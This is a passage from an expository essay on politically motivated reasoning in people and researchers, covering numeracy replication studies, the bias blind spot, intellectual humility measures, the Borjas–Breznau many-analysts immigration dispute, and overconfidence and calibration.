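Most attempts to repeat the numeracy result have failed. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures was *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), in which 746 Western Europeans worked on a problem about immigration. Political outlook affected their answers, but the more numerate participants were no more divided than the rest. Another was *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), which found no political bias when 1,114 Democrats and Republicans interpreted tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

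Kahan and Peters suggested that early replications might have failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore checked with one of the original authors that their survey panel would be representative enough, and recruited 2,355 Americans from it, twice as many as in the original experiment. They gave participants problems with the original numbers but on five topics, including gun control, health care and taxes. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved their answers by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the right answer suited them.

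On gun control, the original topic, the result even leaned in the opposite direction. The gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was 19 points among the less numerate half of participants and 2 points among the more numerate half, though this difference could be due to chance.

Stagnaro and colleagues also considered whether people were relying on their prior beliefs about the policy. Accounting for these beliefs reduced the effect of political alignment only from 9.3 points to 8.1. People don't need to consult their opinions to say what a table shows, but those who cannot do the calculation may use their opinions to guess.

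Experiments in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) suggest that much of the bias is guessing of this kind. Participants read a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism, and they tended to find the answer that fitted their ideology. When they saw the same problem again with instructions for the calculation, the bias fell only slightly. In a second experiment, the researchers printed the percentages in the table, so participants could see the answer without much work. They mostly accepted it, and the bias fell substantially.

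### Reflection and changing one's mind

Reading a table correctly is different from changing one's mind. In surveys, the Democrats and Republicans with the most education or scientific knowledge often disagree the most about subjects such as climate change and fracking, and this pattern made the idea of biased experts attractive. But Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, point out that most experiments on such bias asked people to evaluate information and did not measure what they believed afterwards. People's evaluations and their later beliefs can differ, as they did in the death penalty experiments. In Kunda's caffeine experiment, the women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the research but still raised their estimates of their own risk considerably.

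Tappin and colleagues asked 501 Americans how likely 16 political statements were to be true. One false statement was that only 10 cents of every dollar at the Clinton Foundation went to charitable causes. After each estimate, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that it had a two-thirds chance of being correct. They later gave a second estimate for each statement. Someone who began at 60% and saw TRUE should have moved to 75%, because the message doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3. Participants also took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions whose obvious answers are wrong to measure the tendency to stop and think.

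People with higher test scores ended closer to the estimates Bayes' rule required. The relationship was modest (a rank correlation of −.20 between score and error), so in a pair of participants, the higher scorer was more accurate about 60% of the time. When the researchers measured errors as ratios instead of differences, the correlation was only −.06, which could be due to chance.

Higher scorers also responded more to politically welcome messages, and less to unwelcome ones, than lower scorers did. They were more accurate in doing so, because the lowest scorers had changed their views too much after unwelcome messages and too little after welcome ones. The difference therefore reflects greater accuracy, though it resembles the selective use of skill that Kahan and colleagues described.

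A second study was less reassuring, because low scorers changed their beliefs too little after both kinds of message, and higher scorers did clearly better only after welcome ones. Someone who becomes less cautious only about welcome messages can become both more accurate and more uneven in how she responds to evidence. Tappin and colleagues still judge that neither study supports the idea that reflection magnifies bias. But their one-word messages were much simpler than the arguments people meet in politics, so we can learn little from the studies about people who are skilled at finding flaws in arguments.

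In a more recent study, *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 4,963 ratings of news messages from 504 people in the UK. Participants favoured messages that suited them, on political and other topics. Reflection was at most weakly associated with this bias. On political topics, it was more likely to be associated with less bias than with more. The results for inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response, were inconclusive.

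### More accurate but no less biased

Whether ability protects people depends partly on whether protection means greater accuracy or less bias. Suppose less able people answer 60% of questions correctly when the truth suits them and 40% when it does not, while more able people answer 75% and 55% correctly. The more able people are more accurate on both kinds of question, but both groups have a bias of 20 points.

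In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave people in Austria, Germany and the UK a difficult news quiz about immigration, climate change, inequality, and scientific and health topics that attract conspiracy theories. People who did better on a reasoning test, and people with more education, gave more correct answers, including answers that conflicted with their own views. Overall, though, ability did not change the size of the bias toward those views. The bias was also large, and ability affected answers as much as bias did only when people very low in both reasoning and education were compared with people very high in both.

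Science was the exception. More educated people did no better on those questions, and the gap between their welcome and unwelcome answers was wider. This may be because they held stronger opinions on the subject. In a second round, participants saw a partly reliable report on each answer and could change their minds. On science, people with higher reasoning scores were more inclined to resist reports that contradicted their views. The result covers only one of four topics and needs to be replicated, but it suggests that Kahan and colleagues may have been right about some questions, those in which able people are most invested.

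Cefala and colleagues suggest that complex topics provoke more bias in general. Their evidence for this claim is weaker because it comes largely from comparing their quiz with easier ones in other studies, and those studies differed in other ways too.

### The bias blind spot

An able person might still correct her bias if she could notice it, but people tend to think they are less biased than others. The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this tendency the "bias blind spot" in 2002. They described several common biases to participants, who on average said they were less prone to these biases than their peers or the average American.

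Pronin's explanation is that people judge whether a colleague is biased by what he does and what he has to gain, but judge whether they are biased themselves by searching their thoughts for a sign of it. They find none. But people are usually unaware of biases of this kind, so finding no sign of one is only weak evidence that they are unbiased. Suppose such a search finds nothing 95% of the time for people who are biased on a question and 99% of the time for people who are not. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that she was biased should lower that estimate only to 49% after finding nothing.

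The two economists at the start made this mistake. She saw a motive in his published defence, and he saw one in her union work. Both may have been right about the other, but neither considered their own motive.

Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that intelligent people were at least as blind to their own biases as everyone else. People without this blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases, so admitting that one is probably biased does not remove the bias.

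Some people really are less biased than average, so the blind spot does not show that any particular person is wrong about herself. Later experiments also suggest that the blind spot comes partly from how people interpret the researchers' questions, not from poor self-knowledge. Even so, introspection is a weak test of bias, however large the blind spot is.

### People who approve of bias

When Jettinghoff (2025) asked people directly in *Believe What You Will*, many approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals guide their factual beliefs alongside accuracy. Kunda and most later psychologists had assumed that people want to be objective and so must hide their bias from themselves. In Jettinghoff's experiments, people who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved showed no sign of one.

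This complicates the survey by Ditto and colleagues, in which 98% of people agreed that rating a study's methods by its politics showed bias. Someone can recognise bias without objecting to it. A mother who says she will believe in her son's innocence whatever the police find doesn't think she is being objective. In Holton's terms, she is wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived.

Self-deception remains a possible explanation, however. In Jettinghoff's final two experiments, even people who said that beliefs should follow the evidence were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when it served a moral cause. They may not have noticed the inconsistency. People who approve of bias in general may also fail to notice it in a particular case.

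Jettinghoff thinks the way his participants treated anecdotes challenges the view that prior beliefs explain apparent bias. It is reasonable to be suspicious of good evidence that contradicts much other evidence, but his participants also gave more weight to weak evidence, such as one non-expert's opinion, when they liked its conclusion. The challenge only partly succeeds, because a source that says something plausible also deserves a little more trust, as Ruth's institute did. That could justify trusting an anecdote slightly more, but not using a different standard for what kind of thing counts as evidence.

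### What psychologists mean by intellectual humility

If ability and introspection offer limited protection from bias, a disposition to expect one's own mistakes might offer more. Psychologists have studied this disposition intensively since the 2010s under the name of intellectual humility. Ballantyne, in *Recent work on intellectual humility*, describes the field as being in "conceptual disarray". Researchers define intellectual humility as willingness to reconsider one's views, an accurate assessment of one's own intellect, or a lack of concern with one's own importance, and many combine these definitions.

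A person can meet one definition of intellectual humility but not another. A vain scholar may know exactly which subjects she is weak in, while a colleague who cares nothing for status may have no idea of his own weak subjects. Ballantyne suggests that there may be no single trait called intellectual humility. The definitions come closest to agreeing on the recognition of one's intellectual limits. In a 2022 review of the questionnaires, Tenelle Porter and colleagues treated this as the core and sorted the rest by whether an item concerns oneself or other people, and whether it concerns private thoughts or visible behaviour.

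Most research on intellectual humility relies on questionnaires. Musholt and colleagues (2026), in *Developing intellectual humility*, report that 16 of the 20 measures published in the preceding decade were questionnaires. Respondents typically indicate whether they accept that their beliefs may be wrong. Some questionnaires cover a single subject, such as gun control, because a person who is humble in general may be arrogant about a particular belief. In disputes over evidence, the relevant humility is humility about the disputed belief.

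Researchers can also ask people who know the participant. Friends can say whether she admits mistakes, but they cannot observe her private doubts, and they sometimes disagree. A third method is to set a task. In one study, children aged six to eight could answer questions themselves or pass them to someone more knowledgeable. Tasks show what people do instead of what they say about themselves, but each covers only one artificial situation, and a child might pass a question along because she is bored.

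### What humbler people do differently

People who score higher on intellectual humility questionnaires tend to have more general knowledge, according to research by Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues described in *People with greater intellectual humility have superior general knowledge* (Jarrett, 2019). They also tend to evaluate evidence more carefully. *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* reports that Mark Leary and colleagues found high scorers more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments. Other studies link high scores to less political bias and more interest in opposing views.

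Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, found that humbler people were better at telling true information from misinformation (greater sensitivity, in signal detection terms) and had more insight into their own accuracy. They were not more inclined to call things false, so their better discernment did not come from doubting everything, which would also have led them to reject true claims.

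There is less evidence on whether humble people change their minds more readily. The most direct evidence comes from the quiz by Cefala and colleagues, who measured overconfidence by asking participants to guess their scores. Among participants who did not underestimate their scores, those who overestimated more revised their answers less after seeing new information. This measures a lack of humility through behaviour rather than people's descriptions of themselves.

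### Whether people can rate their own humility

Relying on self-descriptions is a serious problem. A humble person may hesitate to call herself humble, and an arrogant one may rate himself as very humble, perhaps sincerely. Westbrook (2021) notes in *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale* that early research depended on self-ratings despite this worry. Similarly, Dolan (2025) reports in *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits* that the people who were worst at spotting profound-sounding nonsense tended to think they were better at it than others. Part of that pattern is inevitable, since someone at the bottom of a ranking can misjudge her place only by putting it too high.

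Self-ratings of intellectual humility are somewhat informative. They have small to moderate correlations (about .1 to .3, by the usual convention) with ratings by people who know the person, and some correlation with behaviour such as seeking information. At .1, if someone rates herself as humbler than most, there is about a 53% chance that her friends would also place her in the humbler half. At .3, the chance is about 60%. That is enough to detect a pattern among hundreds of people but far too little for judging one person, including oneself.

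Studies agree least on the most important question, whether intellectually humble people are better at judging their own accuracy. Musholt and colleagues cite work by Thomas Costello and others in which self-rated humility was not reliably associated with well-judged confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Prike and colleagues that humbler people had more insight into their accuracy. Some other studies have found that humbler people overestimate their knowledge less, but people can do that by lowering their confidence in everything, without getting any better at telling which of their answers are right.

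Questionnaires on intellectual humility seem to partly measure something other than humility. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, people who rated themselves as humbler were also more agreeable and open to experience, but observers' ratings of humility in discussions were mostly unrelated to personality. Two measures of the same trait would probably correlate similarly with other traits, although the observers' ratings may just have been less precise. People who like to make a good impression also give themselves higher scores. Asking people what they did in a particular recent disagreement reduces this problem, because they can consult a specific memory instead of their general opinion of themselves.

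### What the correlations leave open

Even a perfect measure of humility would not show that humility makes people reason better. Learning a subject may make people humbler by revealing how much they don't know, or intelligence may produce both humility and knowledge. Some correlations also result from how questionnaires define humility. If a scale counts respect for opposing views as part of humility, high scorers will naturally report more interest in opposing views.

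High scores also don't always indicate good judgement. Musholt and colleagues point out that a person could score as humble on the questionnaires even if she lacked confidence to a harmful degree. But epistemic humility requires her to be confident when she has good grounds. An economist who agrees that all her beliefs may be wrong could score well and still be far too confident or far too unsure about the minimum wage. To find out, someone would have to compare her stated confidence with how often she is right.

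## What happens when researchers with different views analyse the same data

Researchers who analyse the same data to answer the same question often get different results, even when all their methods are defensible. It is less clear whether they tend to get results that suit their politics. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) is the main study to report this tendency, but two sociologists who reanalysed its data have seriously challenged it.

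### Defensible choices that change the answer

An economist studying whether minimum wages reduce employment has to choose, among other things, which years and regions to include, whether to count jobs or hours, and which other influences to adjust for. Five such decisions, each with three reasonable options, allow 243 different analyses. Methodologists call this freedom analytic flexibility.

When reasonable analyses of the same data give different results, a researcher can favour the result he wants without meaning to. Suppose half of the reasonable analyses show job losses, and he expects or hopes to find them. He tries one analysis at random, and if it shows no losses, he wonders whether he chose the right regions and tries another. If he allows himself three attempts and stops at the first that shows losses, he will report losses about 88% of the time. He may have a good reason for each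 new attempt, but he would not have looked for one if the first result had satisfied him. Readers of the published paper usually see only the last analysis.

In a many-analysts study, many independent teams use the same data to answer the same question, so any differences in their results must come from how they analysed the data.

### Seventy-one teams and one question

Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke began a large study of this kind, the Crowdsourced Replication Initiative, in 2018. They asked teams of one to three researchers whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Some earlier studies had found that it does, others that it has no effect or increases support.

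Each team first reproduced a well-known study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had compared 17 countries in 1996 and 2006 and found no effect. The teams then extended the analysis however they thought best. They had figures on immigration and the economy, and surveys from 1985 to 2016 in which people said whether the government should be responsible for things like health care, housing and jobs. Everyone who finished the work would be a co-author, whatever they found.

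The 71 teams submitted 1,253 statistical models, and no two teams made the same major decisions or got the same set of numbers. The organisers converted every result into a common measure, the change in the probability that a person supports government provision when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Most estimates were close to zero. But a tenth of them were falls of at least 7.1 percentage points, and another tenth were rises of at least 5.2.

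The more extreme results are hard to take literally. An estimate of −0.071 would mean that a rise in the immigrant share from 5% to 15% reduces support by 71 percentage points, in countries where about 80% of people supported such programmes. These estimates probably reflect instability in some of the models more than any effect of immigration.

The organisers tried to explain why the results differed, but the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs predicted very little. Even after the organisers had recorded every decision they could identify, more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained.

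The disagreement looks worse if one considers only whether each result was statistically significant. An estimate of −0.020 with a standard error of 0.009 passes the usual test, while an estimate of −0.015 with a standard error of 0.010 fails it, though the two are nearly the same. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), in *Reply to Mathur et al*, agreed with critics that researchers should pay more attention to the size of the estimates and their margins of error.

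### Views on immigration and estimates of its effects

Before the teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 to 6. Nearly half chose 5 or 6, the most relaxed answers, while 7.7% chose 1 or 2 and nobody chose 0. According to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*, the economist George Borjas later examined the public data and noticed that these answers correlated with the teams' results. He and Breznau then wrote the 2026 paper.

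They called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members had answered 5 or 6. Because opponents of immigration were rare, they generally called a team anti-immigration if even one member had answered 1 or 2. The table combines figures from the paper and its *Supplementary Materials*.

| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
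| Number of models | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Estimates in the lowest tenth and significant | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Estimates in the highest tenth and significant | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

The averages are in the order one would expect if the teams were biased, but they are close together. The gap became much larger when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, statistical skills, experience with the topic and size. Pro-immigration teams' estimates were then 0.085 higher than anti-immigration teams' (standard error 0.031), which is about two-thirds of the distance between the very low and very high estimates mentioned above (−0.071 and 0.052).

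Borjas and Breznau traced most of this gap to five decisions:

- whether to combine the questions about different social programmes into one measure
- whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

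The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from each combination, then compared the averages for the combinations each side had chosen. Those chosen by pro-immigration teams had averages 0.058 higher than those chosen by anti-immigration teams, or 68% of the 0.085 gap. The share was 54% with another measure of teams' views.

Combinations of choices mattered more than individual ones, and no single choice separated the pro- and anti-immigration teams. For instance, pro-immigration teams used every available country in 25% of their models and anti-immigration teams in 24%, compared with 47% for moderate teams.

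The 68% is probably too high, however. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, so those averages repeat the results they are supposed to explain. If only one team uses a combination, that team's choices will appear to explain its result perfectly, even if something else produced it. Borjas and Breznau also chose these five decisions from 103 in the data after finding that they accounted for much of the variation.

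### Why the first analysis found no link

Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke had previously concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. Borjas and Breznau argue that this earlier analysis could not have detected the effect of politics, because it adjusted for the methods each team used.

Suppose nine out of ten pro-immigration teams measure immigration by yearly arrivals and get 0.03, while the tenth measures it by foreign-born residents and gets −0.03. Among anti-immigration teams, the proportions are reversed. The average is then 0.024 for pro-immigration teams and −0.024 for anti-immigration teams. But an analyst who compares only teams that used the same measure will find no gap between the two sides, and may conclude that politics made no difference. If politics affects results by changing which methods people choose, adjusting for the methods hides that effect.

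Borjas and Breznau are right about this, but it does not follow that politics caused the choices, because the researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned. The two papers also addressed partly different questions. The earlier one examined how much of the variation in estimates researchers' characteristics could explain, which is still very little. The regression that produced the 0.085 gap explains only 7% of that variation, even with discipline, skill and experience included.

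The project also recorded what the researchers expected to find, so the influence of their expectations can be compared with that of their preferences. About 55% expected immigration to reduce support somewhat, and 37% expected no effect. These expectations were almost uncorrelated with their views on immigration law (−0.08) and did not clearly predict their estimates. Adjusting for them left the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams almost unchanged. If that gap is real, it seems to come more from what the researchers wanted to find than from what they expected to find.

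But it is not obvious which answer supporters of immigration would want. A reader commenting on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a Substack post about the dispute, points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for the welfare state. Borjas and Breznau treat support for social programmes as a sign of social cohesion, so a positive estimate makes immigration look good in their terms, but these libertarians could see it as a drawback.

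Other participants had scored the methods without knowing whose they were or what results they had produced. Moderate teams' methods scored highest, at 0.35 standard deviations above average, while anti-immigration teams' methods were 0.03 above and pro-immigration teams' 0.33 below. Borjas and Breznau suggest that politics may have led teams to choose worse methods, but they accept that the reviewers may have preferred conventional methods, which need not be more accurate. Teams with greater statistical skill received lower scores, after adjustment for the other characteristics, which is one reason to take the second possibility seriously.

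### The four teams that dropped out of the comparison

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduce Borjas and Breznau's numbers but reject their conclusion. They object to how Borjas and Breznau coded the teams' disciplines, which version of the results they used and how they weighted the models. The last two choices differ from those Breznau and his colleagues made in the earlier paper.

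The objection about disciplines matters most, because the gap depends heavily on adjusting for them. These figures come from the supplement and count each team equally, unlike the simple averages above.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Discipline | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Discipline, skills and experience | 0.09 | 0.03 |
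| All of these and team size | 0.085 | 0.031 |

When Borjas and Breznau used each team's average answer on the 0-to-6 scale instead of sorting teams into types, they found no link before adjusting for discipline. Statisticians call it suppression when adjusting for a variable reveals or strengthens a link.

A link between researchers' views and their estimates can be genuine even if it appears only after controlling for discipline. Suppose sociologists tend to get lower estimates than political scientists and are more likely to favour immigration. Among sociologists, eight pro-immigration teams average 0.00 and two anti-immigration teams average −0.06. Among political scientists, two pro-immigration teams average 0.10 and eight anti-immigration teams average 0.04. Within each discipline, pro-immigration teams' estimates are 0.06 higher. Across both disciplines, however, each side averages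 0.02, because most pro-immigration teams come from the discipline with lower estimates.

Auspurg and Brüderl warn that suppression is rare and often means that the model is wrong, so researchers who rely on it need to justify the adjustment. Borjas and Breznau's reason is that disciplines teach different methods and may also shape people's politics, so comparing teams from different disciplines could mislead. But if students choose sociology because of their politics and then learn the methods that sociologists use, discipline is one of the ways in which politics affects results. Adjusting for it would then be the same kind of mistake that Borjas and Breznau found in the earlier paper. Researchers cannot tell from the data which account is correct.

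The other difficulty is how they sorted teams with members from several disciplines. They used detailed categories, such as three-person teams of mainly sociologists led by a political scientist, and some categories contained only one team. The model gives each category its own baseline, so it can match the average of a team alone in its category exactly, whatever its politics, and that team has no influence on the estimated effect of politics.

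Auspurg and Brüderl found four such teams, with 80 estimates between them, that contradicted the idea of political bias. When they changed the coding so that these teams counted, the gap was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the earlier paper's version of the results and its weighting. The study had only nine anti-immigration teams, so it is not surprising that a few teams could make this much difference.

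Auspurg and Brüderl call the coding an error. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, call that claim "simply false" and say nothing in the critique requires them to correct their conclusions. Part of the dispute is about wording. An earlier abstract of *Fragile Evidence* said the four teams' data "were excluded", and a later one says "effectively excluded", which is more accurate because Borjas and Breznau's regressions list all 1,253 models.

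Anyone with the public data can check whether the four teams influence the estimate. Whether the coding was an error is more a matter of judgement. The supplement describes the categories openly, so they look deliberate, but few people would choose to ignore four of 71 teams.

The supplement offers Borjas and Breznau some support. When they used only the lead researcher's discipline, the gap fell to 0.068 (standard error 0.028) but remained significant. When they gave every combination of disciplines its own category, the gap was 0.080 (0.032). The second check does little to answer this objection, because it spreads 71 teams over 28 categories and so probably leaves more teams as the only one in their category.

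### Counting models on both sides

Both pairs of authors used a specification curve to try to show that their conclusion did not depend on a few convenient choices. To make one, a researcher runs many reasonable versions of an analysis and orders the estimates from lowest to highest. Readers can then see whether most versions agree and which choices change the result.

Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions and found a statistically significant link with politics in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, found such a link in only three of them, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it.

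Both counts can be correct because they include different versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau varied how they measured politics and results, among other things. Auspurg and Brüderl tried other discipline codes, weights and sets of adjustments. They also ran models with one average result per team.

A large count also does not settle the matter, because the 883 versions reuse the same 71 teams and so are not 883 separate tests. If most versions share a doubtful choice, that choice will affect most of the results. Borjas and Breznau reason that about 10% of models will miss a real effect, but that comparison would be fair only if the models were more like independent studies.

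Auspurg had already argued with other researchers about which models belong in such an exercise, favouring a smaller set that researchers can justify. In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answered that researchers disagree about what is justified and that a model she recommends can increase bias. The Loop's *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science* describes the opposite approach, which samples 250,000 estimates from a very broad range of models to find out which choices matter most. Such a broad range may include many bad models, but it gives the researcher who sets it less power over the answer than a narrow one would.

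The threshold for calling a result "significant" can also vary. In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman noticed that Borjas and Breznau's original tables marked results as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time. A table in their reply used 20%. Readers of his blog pointed out that economists often use 10%, but he had never seen anyone use 20%. Gelman does not think a result that misses a threshold should count as zero, but he would prefer Borjas and Breznau to say openly that their data are noisy.

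His advice applies to both sides. The original estimate of 0.085 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15, so the effect could be small or very large even if the model is right. If another reasonable model gave 0.04 with the same standard error, the result would be compatible with both no effect and the original estimate. Auspurg and Brüderl have shown that these data do not provide robust evidence of political bias, but the teams may still have been biased.

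By June 2026, people on both sides were also questioning their opponents' motives. In the 23 June version of their reply, Breznau and Borjas observed that Auspurg and Brüderl had rechecked more than ten studies and found every one fragile, and suggested that Auspurg and Brüderl might be biased themselves. Smith (2026), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, accused Borjas of wanting to conclude that immigration is bad and of not caring about errors that help him reach that conclusion.

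A critic's record is some reason to check his work carefully. We can learn less from it about ten fragile studies if he picked them because he already doubted them, and almost nothing about whether four particular teams dropped out of a comparison. As with Paul's search for flaws in unwelcome reports, a real flaw counts regardless of why someone looked for it.

The case for political bias in this experiment is weak. Borjas found the pattern by looking through data that Breznau and his colleagues had collected for another purpose, one of the groups being compared has only nine teams, and the size of the pattern depends on a disputed adjustment. Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory and acknowledge that some researchers may not have admitted to anti-immigration views because they knew the organisers would see their answers.

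### Reviewers who see only one conclusion

Experiments on reviewers avoid many of these problems, because the researchers can change a study's conclusion and leave everything else the same. Borjas and Breznau describe two such experiments. In 1975, Stephen Abramowitz and colleagues asked psychologists to review a manuscript comparing student activists who had occupied a university building with other students. One version reported that the activists had higher well-being, and the other that they had lower. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when it reported that the activists had higher well-being.

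Henning Finseraas and colleagues published a similar experiment in 2022. They asked researchers in Norway to evaluate an invented study of relations between the majority population and minorities, and randomly varied whether its conclusion supported left-liberal views. Researchers who saw the left-liberal conclusion rated the same research design more highly.

These results are more troubling than similar ones from students or the public because they come from experts judging work in their own field. The Norwegian researchers could read the design they were rating, so reasonable doubt about a surprising result is a weak defence of their ratings.

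Reviewers' preference for certain conclusions could distort the literature even if every analyst were impartial. Suppose equal numbers of sound studies support each side of a question, and reviewers accept 60% of the studies whose conclusions they like and 40% of the rest. Journals will then publish three studies supporting the side reviewers favour for every two supporting the other.

### Whether published work is biased

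Jay Van Bavel and colleagues argue that there is limited evidence of ideological bias in published research. The experiments on reviewers do not refute this, because a reviewer's rating is only one step towards publication and editors usually consult several people. Biases can also cancel out when the people involved disagree. That is less likely in a field where most people share the same politics. Among the 158 researchers in the immigration project, strong supporters of looser laws outnumbered strong opponents by about six to one.

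Honeycutt and Jussim (2020) take the other side in *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research*, which discusses a 2019 debate among political psychologists about whether ideological diversity affects research quality. Psychologists who wanted to protect their beliefs and standing would firmly deny that politics biases their work. But, as Honeycutt and Jussim recognise, psychologists would also deny it if the accusation were unfair, so the denial is little evidence either way.

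More direct evidence comes from economics. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) inferred economists' political leanings from the language of their papers, and compared these leanings with the economists' estimates of quantities that matter for policy. One was how much the taxable income of the highest earners falls when their tax rate rises. The more it falls, the lower the best tax rate. The implied best rate fell from 84% with the most left-wing author's estimate to 58% with the most right-wing author's.

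This shows that politics and published results can be correlated, with large consequences for policy, but not that the politics came first. An economist who finds that high earners respond strongly to taxes may become more conservative as a result. The 26-point difference is also between the two extremes. Still, this evidence makes it hard to be confident that published estimates are politically neutral.

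### A test that could settle it

To test whether politics affects analysis, experimenters could do to analysts what Abramowitz and Finseraas did to reviewers. They would recruit researchers with opposing views and randomly give each team one of two versions of an invented dataset. The second version would reverse the outcome, so that any analysis showing a 3-point rise in the first would show a 3-point fall in the second.

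If teams choose their methods without regard to the answer, their average results from the two versions should add up to zero. If pro-immigration teams instead averaged 0.04 with the first version and −0.01 with the second, something would be raising their estimates by 0.015 with either version. Because the versions are assigned at random, the experimenters would not need to argue about how to adjust for discipline.

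Results that lean in one direction could still reflect what researchers expect rather than what they want, since people check surprising results more thoroughly. The experimenters should ask the researchers what they expect to find and what they want to find, and recruit enough people for whom the two differ. The near-zero correlation in the immigration project suggests such people are common.

Borjas and Breznau propose recording every step of the analysis, including the models researchers try and then discard. The record would show whether teams keep working after an unwelcome result and stop after a welcome one. Borjas and Breznau suggest this could happen innocently, because time is limited and a researcher who has found an appealing story has less reason to keep looking.

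The study would also need more teams, split evenly between the two sides. With 35 teams on each side instead of 31 and 9, the margin of error on the gap between them would be more than a third smaller, if the results varied as much as before. Recruiting large numbers of researchers is possible. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, ran a randomised online experiment on ideological bias with 2,425 economists in 19 countries, though answering a survey takes far less work than analysing data. The experimenters should also publish their own analysis plan before they see any results, including rules for classifying mixed teams, such as a sociologist working with two political scientists.

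## Stated confidence checked against outcomes

Nobody knows how immigration affects support for social programmes, which is one reason the argument over the 71 teams is hard to settle. With quiz questions, physical measurements and elections, the answer eventually becomes known, so people who stated their confidence beforehand can check how often they were right. Most are too confident, by an amount that depends on the questions. A good record on questions that get answered is weak evidence that someone's confidence is justified on questions that never are.

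### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one actually did, as when a student believes she got five questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking one did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that one's answer is right. Researchers usually measure overprecision by asking people for ranges, such as a range they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. In early studies, these 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

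Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes, students got 0.7 questions right on average and thought they had got 1.5, but they underrated themselves compared with other students. On the easy quizzes, they got 8.9 right and thought they had got 8.6, but they overrated themselves compared with others. Whether students seemed overconfident therefore depended on how hard the quiz was and on whether they were estimating their own scores or comparing themselves with others.

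People can show either pattern without being vain. Suppose a student expects to get 5 out of 10 on a test, gets 1, and has only a rough sense of how she did. She might sensibly guess a score between the two, say 2. She knows even less about how everyone else did, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, say 3.5. If the others also got 1, she has overestimated her own score and wrongly placed herself below them.

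Overprecision is harder to explain away. The students' 90% ranges contained the true score 73% of the time. Most of the shortfall came from guesses made before they saw the quiz, when the figure was 55%. After they took it, their ranges contained their own or another student's score about 86% of the time, still below 90%. Moore and Healy admit that their theory does not predict overprecision. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues find that people are aware of how little they know but do not know how to allow for it when they assign probabilities. Thaler argues that motives add to overprecision on political questions, but motives probably don't explain it on questions such as the length of the Nile, where few people have much at stake.

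### Calibration curves and the Brier score

To draw a calibration curve, a researcher collects many predictions with stated probabilities, groups those with similar probabilities, and works out what share of each group came true. This table shows the results for an imaginary forecaster.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 10 | 25% |
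| 30% | 30 | 11 | 37% |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% |

The curve plots the last column against the first. A perfectly calibrated person's curve is a diagonal line, because things she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. This forecaster's curve is too flat, because things she thinks nearly certain happen less often than she says, and things she thinks unlikely happen more often.

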